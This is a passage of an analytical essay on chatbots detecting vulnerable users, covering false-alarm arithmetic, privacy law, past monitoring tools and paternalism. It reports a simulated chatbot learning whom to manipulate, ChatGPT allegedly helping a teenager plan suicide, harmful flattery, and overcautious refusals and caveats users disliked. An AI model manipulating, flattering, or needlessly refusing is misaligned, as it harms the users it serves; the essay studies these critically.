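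These rates are also per message, so a system that monitors people over time has many chances to be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 39% of harmless users at least once in 16 messages. In practice the errors will cluster, because a user whose way of writing triggers one false flag will probably trigger more. This lowers the number of people wrongly flagged, but some of them will be flagged repeatedly.

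The proprietary models probably detect delusions much better. With deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested help 67% of the time at the first sign of mild distress, and almost always by the eighth turn. But Aquilina and colleagues scored only the replies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and never asked either model to say who was deluded. Every simulated user ended up in danger, so a model that recommended a therapist to everybody would have scored perfectly on suggesting help.

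Other new benchmarks test detection directly. CRADLE Bench (2026), for example, compares models' judgements about several kinds of crisis with clinicians' labels. But crises usually make up a far larger share of such benchmarks than of ordinary use, so a good score wouldn't show how many alarms would be false in a product with millions of users.

### What companies run now

The large developers already run detectors, most of them for suicide and self-harm. According to Anthropic, a small AI model separate from Claude scans conversations on Claude.ai for these subjects and can trigger a banner with helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* accepts false alarms on the grounds that it is better to offer unneeded support than to miss somebody. If the user dismisses the banner, it won't return for about two hours.

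Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes two levels of response in Gemini. A "Help is available" panel appears when a user may need information about mental health, and a one-touch connection to a crisis hotline when there are signs of a possible suicidal crisis.

By October 2025, OpenAI was switching to safer models when it detected a sensitive conversation, which some users resented. It has also trained ChatGPT to respond to possible signs of delusion and mania, as well as to suicidal thoughts.

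Originally, a warning sign in one chat could be lost when the user opened another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries" to address this. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes fall somewhere between detecting a state and labelling a person. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not necessarily record a user's growing belief that a colleague is a spy.

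A detector can also be used to alert other people. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative to be alerted if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. When the automated system detects a possible risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the conversation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no transcript, and OpenAI acknowledges that the alert may not always reflect what the user is going through. Parents with a linked account can get similar alerts about a teenager.

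The system most like a vulnerability label is age prediction, which OpenAI announced for ChatGPT's consumer plans in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it uses the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their usage patterns and the age of the account. If it predicts that a user may be under 18, the account gets teenage protections even if they gave an adult date of birth. Adults can remove these protections by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. Age matters even more on Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, which announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats.

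Age prediction is also the only one of these systems with a known error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* also describes adults stuck in teen mode, though it isn't clear how many. If the system misclassified 1% of 800 million adults, that would be 8 million people.

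Age should be easy to identify, because a developer can train the system on people whose age is known. An identity document can also confirm a user's age, whereas no such document shows whether someone is prone to psychosis.

None of the companies' documents described here gives a false-alarm or miss rate for a detector of distress, delusion or suicide risk. Most of the figures they do give are about the models' replies. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its three newest models had responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, while refusing fewer than one harmless request in a thousand. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time. These results are useful, but they don't measure detection, since a model could reply well to a user whom the separate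 banner system had missed.

OpenAI's figures for safety summaries are harder to interpret. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes about a person's past. In an outside test using teenage accounts, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis. The test checked for misses in fairly obvious cases but didn't measure how often Claude shows the same resources to people who are fine.

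### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector for something rare produces many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to its 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

The calculation needs three quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of users who have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of those people whom the detector flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, is then

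sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Suppose that 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 700 people, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would flag 630 of the 700. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. Of the roughly 10,600 people flagged, only 6% would be real cases. Specificity matters enormously:

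| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False positives | Flagged people who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

Qwen's assessment of delusion looked fairly good in the simulations, where half the conversations were with deluded users. If its error rates were the same for users as for single messages, then for every million users it would flag 553 real cases and about 30,000 other people, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

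The 0.07% figure is itself somewhat doubtful for the same reason. If OpenAI counted every user its system flagged, false positives can't have exceeded 0.07% of users, so the specificity must have been at least 99.93%. But even at 99.95%, false positives would make up about 0.05% of users, leaving only 0.02% as real cases. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it didn't say so in the announcement.

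A second check can remove many of the false positives. If a more careful model or a human reviewer looked at the 10,600 flagged users and confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the others, 567 real cases and about 500 false ones would remain. About half of the confirmed cases would then be real, but the two checks together would miss 133 real cases per million users instead of 70. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a convincing piece of fiction might fool both.

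Human review is also expensive at this scale. With 900 million weekly users, even the detector with 99.9% specificity would flag nearly 1.5 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take about 3,000 full-time staff. A small team can therefore review only the most serious alarms, or those from people who have signed up for the feature.

Whether a 6% success rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. With 16 false positives for every real case, a response does more good than harm if its benefit to a person who needs it is more than 16 times its harm to a person who doesn't. A dismissible banner could easily meet that standard, but a call to a relative might not.

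Flags would be correct more often for more common vulnerabilities. If 1% of users had the condition, almost half the people flagged by the detector with 99% specificity would have it. But common vulnerabilities, such as isolation or a tendency to odd beliefs, are often harder to see in a conversation than a manic episode, and probably no detector could identify them with 99% specificity.

### The record of suicide prediction

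Psychiatrists have long faced a similar problem in predicting suicide, with discouraging results. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies in which researchers classed psychiatric patients as being at higher or lower risk of suicide. About 5% of the higher-risk patients died by suicide over an average of roughly five years, and nearly half of all suicides were among lower-risk patients. Clinicians who concentrated their help on the higher-risk group would have given most of it to people who were not going to die by suicide, and missed nearly half of those who were.

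More data and better statistics have not made suicide reliably predictable. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models. Most were accurate overall, but usually no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so during the study. Under national guidance in England, clinicians should not use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment.

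Detecting mania is easier in one respect than predicting suicide, because the mania is already happening, whereas a suicide is a rare event that may be months away. Chatbots also receive far more of some people's thoughts than a doctor gets from a questionnaire. But a doctor can examine the patient, read the medical history and ring the family.

Identifying someone as vulnerable to flattery means predicting that the same agreeable reply will hurt them more than it hurts others. In that respect, the task is more like predicting suicide than spotting mania. None of the detectors described here was tested against that outcome. Researchers have compared the detectors' judgements with the instructions given to simulated users or with clinicians' opinions, but not with what later happened to people who received flattering replies. A detector could agree perfectly with a psychiatrist about who is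 deluded and still be poor at finding the people whom a less flattering chatbot would help.

### Whose messages a detector misreads

False positives will affect some people more than others. In one simulation by Aquilina and colleagues, a 50-year-old Latina former teacher with no delusion was arguing with her sister about their mother's care. She wanted to try sage smudging and lavender oil instead of the hospital's medication, and felt that the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. Llama 3.1 8B classified her as having a spiritual or messianic delusion and generated an instruction for itself to challenge her thinking. It then responded with a question about what made her think the doctors were giving up.

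The danger in this conversation was that the mother might have gone without medicine she needed. But the daughter wasn't deluded, and a reply about the medicine would have been more useful than one that questioned her grip on reality. Psychiatrists do not normally count a belief as a delusion if other members of the person's culture or religion generally share it. A model that sees only a few messages may not know which community a user belongs to, and so whether a belief is ordinary there or alarming.

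Small differences in accuracy between groups can have large effects. Suppose a detector has 97% specificity for a religious minority that makes up a tenth of users, and 99% for everyone else. Members of the minority would be three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and would account for a quarter of all false positives. The overall specificity would be 98.8%, which would not show the disparity.

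Dialect could cause similar errors. Nobody seems to have measured this for detectors of delusion, but it has happened with software that detects abusive language. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that such software was up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. A detector trained mainly on one group's way of describing distress might misread another group's slang or exaggeration, or fail to notice that somebody was serious.

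Novelists and people who play characters with a chatbot are also hard to classify. A detector that treated fiction as literal would flag thousands of them, but one that ignored fiction would miss people like the participant in the study of 19 chat logs whose story-writing turned into a delusion. Anthropic shows its banner for dark fiction too, which is sensible when the banner is the only response. It would be much less sensible if the flag changed how Claude treated the writer from then on.

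### The cost of missing someone

Developers can usually reduce false positives by making a detector stricter, but it will then miss more people. OpenAI has acknowledged cases in which ChatGPT failed to block content it should have, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The people a detector misses may be the ones who most need help, if Morrin and colleagues are right that some high-risk patients say very little.

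A chatbot can also respond harmfully to a user whose vulnerability is easy to detect. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly went on to help him plan his death. The danger he was in should have been easy to detect, and a more sensitive detector would have made no difference unless it changed the chatbot's replies.

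Missing a vulnerable user does more harm when the detector is the only protection. If a developer made ChatGPT less flattering only for flagged users, a detector with 90% sensitivity would leave 70 people with signs of psychosis or mania per million users talking to the flattering version. Among 900 million users, that is 63,000 people a week.

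## What inferring vulnerability does to privacy

A woman who tells a chatbot that she has bipolar disorder knows what she has revealed and could have kept it to herself. But suppose she mentions only that she has started three businesses this week and repainted her kitchen at 4 a.m., and the system concludes that she is manic. She never told it that she was, and she may not know it has drawn that conclusion. If she finds out, she will have trouble correcting it, and her denial may count against her, since people with mania often don't realise they are ill.

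Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish this kind of inference from a chatbot's memory. A memory is a fact taken from what the user wrote, while an inference combines such facts with general knowledge to reach a conclusion the user never stated. Many chatbots let users read and delete their memories, but deleting a memory might not delete the conclusions drawn from it. Users can only partly protect themselves by being careful about what they type, because people are poor at guessing what a model can infer from their words.

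### How users react to inferences about them

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Each participant rated about twelve inferences. Participants chose half of these, and the software picked the rest because it classified them as especially sensitive.

Most reactions were curious rather than distressed. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 across the 215 inferences, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that people found intrusive averaged 1.74 for comfort when they were also surprising and 3.17 when they were expected. One woman who read that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to be able to make it.

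Participants didn't welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. They were also much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences (2.58) than with the chatbot's own developer using them to improve conversations (3.75). They wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have some expire when the conversation that produced them ended.

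One participant was bothered less by visible recommendations than by a chatbot changing how it talked to them, and said of the latter, "that's when it gets creepy". A chatbot that became less flattering only with users it classified as vulnerable would be changing how it talked to them in this way.

The study is small, and its participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI. The researchers did not recruit people at risk of psychosis, who might react differently to learning that software had assessed their mental health. People who would hate the experience were also unlikely to volunteer their chat histories.

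### The law in Europe and the United States

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers processing needed to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which would rarely be true of a chatbot user.

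The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly enough to cover inferences. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption rule that put officials' declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that Article 9 applied because a reader could deduce sexual orientation from that name. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

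Neither case was about a chatbot's assessment of its user, but by the same reasoning, an estimate that a named user is manic would very probably count as health data, even if it were wrong. A developer could not escape the rule by saying it was only looking for signs of risk, not making a diagnosis. Users also have rights to see and correct data about themselves, though it is unclear how anyone would prove that a prediction about their mind was inaccurate.

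HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects information according to who holds it. If a patient tells a hospital doctor that she hasn't slept for five days and feels wonderful, the law protects the doctor's note, but it generally doesn't protect the same words typed to an ordinary chatbot. Marks wrote in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019) that predictions made outside health care were almost completely unregulated. That is less true now, because some states have passed broader laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data. But a user's protection still depends heavily on where she lives.

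### Samaritans Radar

People can react badly to well-meant monitoring, as the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans found after launching Radar on 29 October 2014. This free tool searched tweets for phrases suggesting that someone was struggling. Anyone could sign up to monitor the accounts they followed and get an email when one of those people posted such a phrase. The people it monitored were never told or asked to consent.

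Samaritans suspended the tool nine days later, after many people objected, including Twitter users with mental health problems. Critics feared that people would censor their tweets and lose a place where they found support, and that bullies could use the alerts to find somebody at a low point. The charity apologised, closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The UK's data protection regulator disagreed in a letter reproduced by Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It said that Radar had singled people out and treated them differently, and that an alert from a respected suicide charity carried more weight than the original tweet. The regulator concluded that the tool had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. It also cited press reports that only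 4% of the alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for each real one. But the regulator knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered harm, perhaps because Radar ran for a short time.

### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook introduced a similar system on a much larger scale and kept it. In 2017 it began using AI to find posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. Human reviewers then looked at them and could send the user information about support or, in serious cases, ask the police to check on the user. According to Advisory Board (2019), the company said that by late 2018 it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people.

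Nobody outside Facebook could tell how many of those people had been in danger. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reports that the company would not disclose the system's accuracy. Facebook told Marks that it usually didn't learn what the police had found. It had trained the system on posts that users had reported and on its reviewers' decisions. Marks suggests that the system may therefore have learned to predict what looks like suicide risk to other people.

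Facebook left the European Union out of the launch. A lawyer told VICE News that analysing posts to find out whether someone had depression would require explicit consent. Facebook maintained that the system wasn't diagnostic, and one of its engineers said, "We're not doctors" (Facebook, 2018). That distinction would probably not have helped Facebook under the later European rulings.

In November 2020, the company introduced part of the system in the EU. The system could now make a post less visible or, if very confident that the post broke the rules, remove it. But it still couldn't send the post to a reviewer who might get help for the person who wrote it. In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Mosseri (2020) argues that this gap had a downside. In the United States, automated detection had found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred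 to local organisations or emergency services over three recent months. According to an update, human review began in the UK in April 2022 but had still not begun in the EU.

The European restrictions therefore protected people from unwanted police visits and may also have left some without help. Comparing suicide rates wouldn't easily show which effect was larger, because those rates differ between countries for many other reasons.

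### Storing the result

An inference that a user is vulnerable can do harm as soon as a system makes it, for example if it is wrong and changes the chatbot's replies. Storing the inference adds another risk, because it may later belong to a company other than the one that promised to protect it.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including users' chats, up for auction. Forty-two attorneys general objected. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists.

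Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the chats came with profiles, IP addresses and the "risk scores" the company had given users it flagged. It isn't clear what these scores measured, so they may have had nothing to do with mental health. But an estimate of vulnerability stored in the same way could have been sold too.

Users had reason to think the company would not sell their chats. The attorneys general pointed to a line in its privacy policy saying that it did not sell personal information for money. A Justice Department office calls the policy "ambiguous" and quotes the chatbot telling users that it would share nothing without their permission (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). A chatbot can't guarantee this, because it doesn't control what its owner does with the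 data.

On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The new owner will keep the service running and receive the data so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. The terms exclude accounts of under-18s, although the exclusion might miss a teenager who registered as an adult. A court must still approve the sale, and hearings are scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

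Many users would probably rather keep their chats than lose them, so transferring the data is not obviously wrong. According to Constantin, the attorneys general's stronger objection was that the terms would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but that is weaker than a duty users could enforce.

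### Relatives, police and courts

Sharing an inference can bring help, but it also tells somebody else about the user's state of mind. Relatives are often the best people to notice that someone is ill, but the user may be afraid of them. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature reduces this risk by letting adults choose whom it may alert. Teenagers have less choice. According to Reuters' *Instagram to alert parents on teen suicide searches* (2026), Instagram planned to notify parents enrolled in its optional supervision if their child repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm.

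Police have powers that relatives lack, including, in the US, the power to enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent a suicide, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) explains. *AI in Medicine* also warns that Facebook's alerts could lead to prosecution in countries such as Singapore, where attempting suicide was then a crime. Marks describes how police shot and killed John Albers, a high school student, in 2018 after an emergency caller said he had threatened to kill himself during a video chat. Software did not prompt that call, but a false positive from software could send officers into the same situation.

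Courts can also demand records that a company never meant to share. In a custody dispute, a man might seek his former wife's chats to argue that she was unstable, and a stored note reading "possible mania" would be more damaging than the messages it was based on. Deletion policies don't always prevent this. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months.

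### Reuse for advertising or engagement

A developer could also use an estimate of a user's vulnerability to make money. Some participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues feared that advertisers would exploit their health problems or other pressures. A person in a manic episode may spend recklessly, so an advertiser could profit from reaching her then.

Using the estimate to increase engagement might be harder to notice. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned from users' backgrounds whom to manipulate, and a stored label such as "lonely" or "easily persuaded" would make that much easier. If developers trained a chatbot on users' approval while it could see the label, it could end up flattering the people they meant to protect even more. Keeping the label out of such training would be sensible, but users couldn't check whether a developer had done so.

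### Whether people would say less

People who know a system is assessing them may hide the signs it looks for. Marks notes that patients already conceal suicidal thoughts from doctors for fear of being judged, hospitalised or medicated against their will. Users of a chatbot that could alert the police might do the same. Others might say more if they expected a useful response.

Detection would get worse if people hid their symptoms. Suppose a detector identifies 90% of at-risk people when they write freely. If a third of them begin to hide their symptoms and it identifies only 30% of that group, its overall sensitivity falls to 70%. Those who hide their symptoms may also get worse advice, because the chatbot has less information about their situation.

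Assessing people secretly would avoid this only until they found out. It would also be hard to reconcile with European law, which requires companies to tell people how they use their data. Finding out would be the kind of surprise that Monteiro's participants disliked, and it could be worse for somebody with paranoid delusions. The woman who believes a colleague is reading her emails would learn that software really had been reading her messages for signs of illness.

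Nobody seems to have measured how much people at risk hold back with chatbots for fear of being monitored or reported. Researchers could find out by telling some users, chosen at random, that the system checks for signs of crisis, telling others that it may also alert someone, and comparing how openly the two groups write afterwards.

### Assessing and then forgetting

A developer could avoid many of these problems by having the model assess the user within one conversation, adjust its replies and then discard the assessment. The developer would keep no label that could be sold, leaked or handed to a court, and a mistake in one conversation would not affect replies in the next. Some of Monteiro's participants also wanted inferences to expire.

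Discarding the vulnerability label after use doesn't remove every privacy problem. European law covers brief processing as well as storage, so the developer would still need a legal basis for the assessment. Discarding the label also achieves little if the developer keeps the conversation, because anyone who later obtained the transcript could use a model, perhaps a better one, to produce the label again. To get the full benefit, the developer would have to delete the transcript as well, which many users wouldn't want.

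A system that keeps no record of past conversations mainly loses the ability to detect changes across them, such as the gradual build-up of risk that Morrin and colleagues describe. Suppose that 0.07% of users are manic, and that a long conversation at 3 a.m. is twice as likely from a manic user as from anyone else. One such conversation raises the probability of mania to only 0.14%. If the system keeps a record of ten in a row and treats each as independent evidence, the odds double ten times and the probability reaches 42%. Without that record, the estimate would be 0.14% every night.

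The real gain from remembering would be smaller because the nights are not independent. Somebody who works night shifts would produce the same pattern every time. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time, which is a compromise, but a short limit loses much of the benefit. In the same example, a system that kept only the last five nights would never get above about 2%.

Deleting every assessment also makes the system harder to check. The developer can't later compare the assessments with what happened to users, and a user who suspects that the chatbot misjudged her has nothing to inspect or correct. A developer could ask a small group of volunteers to let it keep its assessments of them for research. But people who agree may be less worried about privacy than other users and write more openly, so the detector could look more accurate among the volunteers than it is among other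 users.

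## When protection becomes paternalism

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public guide to how its models should behave, includes an invented user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep. The user feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland for the next day. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the chatbot mentions the lack of sleep and suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone close, instead of looking for flights.

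That reply might prevent an expensive and possibly dangerous trip if the user is manic, but if she is a student who has just finished her exams, the chatbot has overruled an adult about her own holiday. A detector that made no mistakes and kept no records would tell these two users apart, but it wouldn't settle what to do about the manic user, because she has also said what she wants.

### Soft and hard paternalism

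Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) explains that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds by whether the choice is voluntary. Soft paternalism interferes with substantially nonvoluntary choices, such as those made by someone who is confused or doesn't know an important fact, while hard paternalism interferes with choices made freely and knowingly. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind, and Coons and Weber point out in *Paternalism* that he questioned whether it counts as paternalism.

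The usual illustration is John Stuart Mill's example of a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict version of soft paternalism, under which the state may interfere only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily. Under that version, the passer-by has to let the man go once he shows that he knows the bridge is unsafe.

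Voluntariness comes in degrees, and Feinberg thought riskier and less reversible choices should meet a higher standard of voluntariness. He was writing about criminal law, as *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* makes clear. A chatbot that won't search for flights imposes no criminal penalty, and the user can find the flights herself in a minute. Hard paternalism is therefore less serious from a chatbot than from the state, though it may still be insulting.

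### A manic user, a lonely user and a mourner

Soft paternalism fits the manic user best, but only for some of her choices. Mania can badly distort a person's judgement of money and risk, but that doesn't justify protecting her from choosing a playlist. Booking flights falls between choosing a playlist and resigning from a job, because she may be able to cancel the flights but might never get the job back. A chatbot could ask how long she has been awake and whether the trip could wait until she has slept, and then show her the flights anyway. By Mill's reasoning, asking is the easiest part to justify because it helps establish whether she is choosing freely, though her answers may not settle that if she doesn't realise she is ill.

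A lonely man who asks a chatbot to be warm with him usually knows what he is asking for. Loneliness is painful, but it doesn't normally stop people from understanding their choices, so refusing him warmth for his own good would be hard paternalism. He might lack some facts, though. If he thinks the chatbot praises him because it has noticed something special about him, it could tell him that it praises nearly everyone. Wanting company can also become a compulsion. Some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues seemed to be developing a habit of going back to a chatbot they no longer enjoyed, and someone with that habit may not be choosing the chatbot freely.

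Warmth and flattery also need different treatment, because a chatbot can be kind to this man and still tell him he was wrong to shout at his sister. Declining to flatter him hardly interferes with his choices, since nobody is entitled to agreement. A developer starts to look paternalistic if it lets the chatbot flatter everyone except lonely people, on the grounds that lonely people can't be trusted with flattery.

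The mourner has the best claim to be left alone. The woman who felt forgiven by a chatbot imitating her grandmother knew it wasn't real, so her choice was informed, and it harmed nobody else. Feinberg's principle would protect it even if a psychologist could show that she would recover sooner without the chatbot. The woman whose chatbot told her a story about a scarf was less informed, because she didn't know whether the story was true. A reminder that the chatbot can invent memories would give her a fact she lacked and leave the decision to her.

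But people can lose the knowledge that makes a choice informed. The woman who searched for her dead brother through ChatGPT understood how language models work, but lost sight of this after two nights with almost no sleep. If a chatbot had asked her only at the start whether she knew it was just a program, she would have correctly said yes, and the chatbot would have kept relying on that answer after it stopped being true.

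### How likely is likely enough?

A chatbot rarely knows which of these people it is talking to, so it also needs a way to act under uncertainty. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed a standard they called asymmetric paternalism, under which a measure should greatly help people who are making a mistake and do little harm to everyone else. A cooling-off period for a large purchase, for example, meets this standard without the seller having to know which buyers are making a mistake. It can rescue a buyer who signed in a moment of excitement, and it delays a buyer who was sure by at most a few days.

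The same idea gives a simple rule for chatbots. Let *p* be the chance that a user is vulnerable, *B* the benefit of a measure to a vulnerable user, and *C* its cost to anyone else. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The measure does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If a protective measure has a benefit of 10 for a user who needs it and a burden of 1 for a user who doesn't, the chatbot should act when the chance that the user needs it is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Halving the burden lowers the threshold to about 5%. A developer can therefore gain nearly as much by making a measure half as annoying as by making its flags twice as likely to be right.

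The table applies the rule to four measures. The benefits and costs are invented, and nobody has measured them for any chatbot.

| Measure | Benefit to a vulnerable user (*B*) | Cost to anyone else (*C*) | Chance of vulnerability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise less and ask about sleep | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Suggest seeing a doctor | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Refuse to discuss the subject | 10 | 10 | 50% |
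| Alert a relative | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The detector described earlier, whose flags were right 6% of the time, would justify only the change of tone. A student flagged by mistake loses almost nothing if the chatbot replies a little less enthusiastically and asks about her sleep. If it refuses to discuss her trip, she loses the help she came for, and if it tells her father that she may be psychotic, she may spend months explaining herself.

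The drastic measures may also help vulnerable users less than the table assumes. A user who is refused can switch to a chatbot that agrees with him. Alerting a vulnerable woman's violent husband could harm her more than doing nothing, and if it would, then even certainty that she is vulnerable doesn't justify alerting him.

A question about sleep may seem kind the first time but infuriating the twentieth. If the annoyance rises from 0.1 to 1 while the benefit stays at 5, the threshold for asking rises from 2% to 17%. A chatbot should probably stop asking a night-shift nurse about her sleep every night once she has answered.

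Without a detector, *p* is the share of vulnerable people among all users. OpenAI's weekly estimates for signs of psychosis or mania and for possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT are both far below 9%. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives the second as 0.15% of users. Suggesting a doctor to everybody would therefore fail the test easily. But cutting flattery would pass if flattery also harms resilient users, as the experiments on quarrels suggest. Cutting it would then benefit them, so *C* would be negative and the developer wouldn't need to know who was vulnerable.

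Feinberg would not have accepted the rule as it stands, because it ignores whether the vulnerable person is choosing freely. If researchers found that chatbots imitating the dead slow most mourners' recovery, the rule might favour taking one away even from the woman who knew that hers wasn't real. It also lets a benefit to one person offset harm to another, which doesn't help the person wrongly treated as ill. The rule works better as a second test, applied after asking whether there is good reason to doubt that the user's choice is voluntary.

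### What users say about being protected

Many users have objected to changes that OpenAI presented as improvements or protections. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but so many people asked for the old model that it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Users also resented it when OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, software sent the parts of a conversation that showed signs such as acute distress to reasoning models at first, and to an updated GPT-5 Instant from October 2025. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

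A user who had chosen GPT-4o, and perhaps paid for it, could therefore write something sad and get an answer from a different model without having agreed to the change. Switching models is more intrusive than changing the same model's tone. It also shows users who notice it how the software has classified them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI has since adjusted the tone of its models several times. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and "more measured and grounded" in February. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said had fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. It credited user feedback for the changes. Ordinary users evidently noticed drawbacks to the caution. The notes don't show whether vulnerable users felt the same way or were better off with the more cautious versions.

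*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) provides the most detailed account of what users think of flattery. The researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 people wrote on a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025. They read part of it closely and used word lists to estimate how common each view was. About 9.96% of the discussion was positive about flattery or similar behaviour, and 9.46% was negative.

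The near tie means little, because counting words can't reliably detect sarcasm, people who post about ChatGPT are not typical users, and the period includes the protests over GPT-4o. It matters more that the people who valued the flattery were often dealing with trauma or a difficult relationship, had low self-esteem, or had nobody to support them. Some reported that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through an autistic meltdown, and some credited it with saving their lives. Other users in the study considered largely the same groups most at risk of becoming dependent on it.

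A protective measure could therefore take something valuable from the people it is meant to help. In the threshold rule, that loss reduces *B*. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate, because people who depend on flattery may sincerely say it helped them, as would people it did help.

Some of what these users valued was emotional validation rather than flattery. One person who worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to ask for help, instead of just telling them they were wonderful. A chatbot can offer that kind of validation without endorsing a false belief. Noshin and colleagues also found complaints about cold replies, so some of the anger over losing GPT-4o may have been about coldness, which a developer can avoid without bringing the flattery back.

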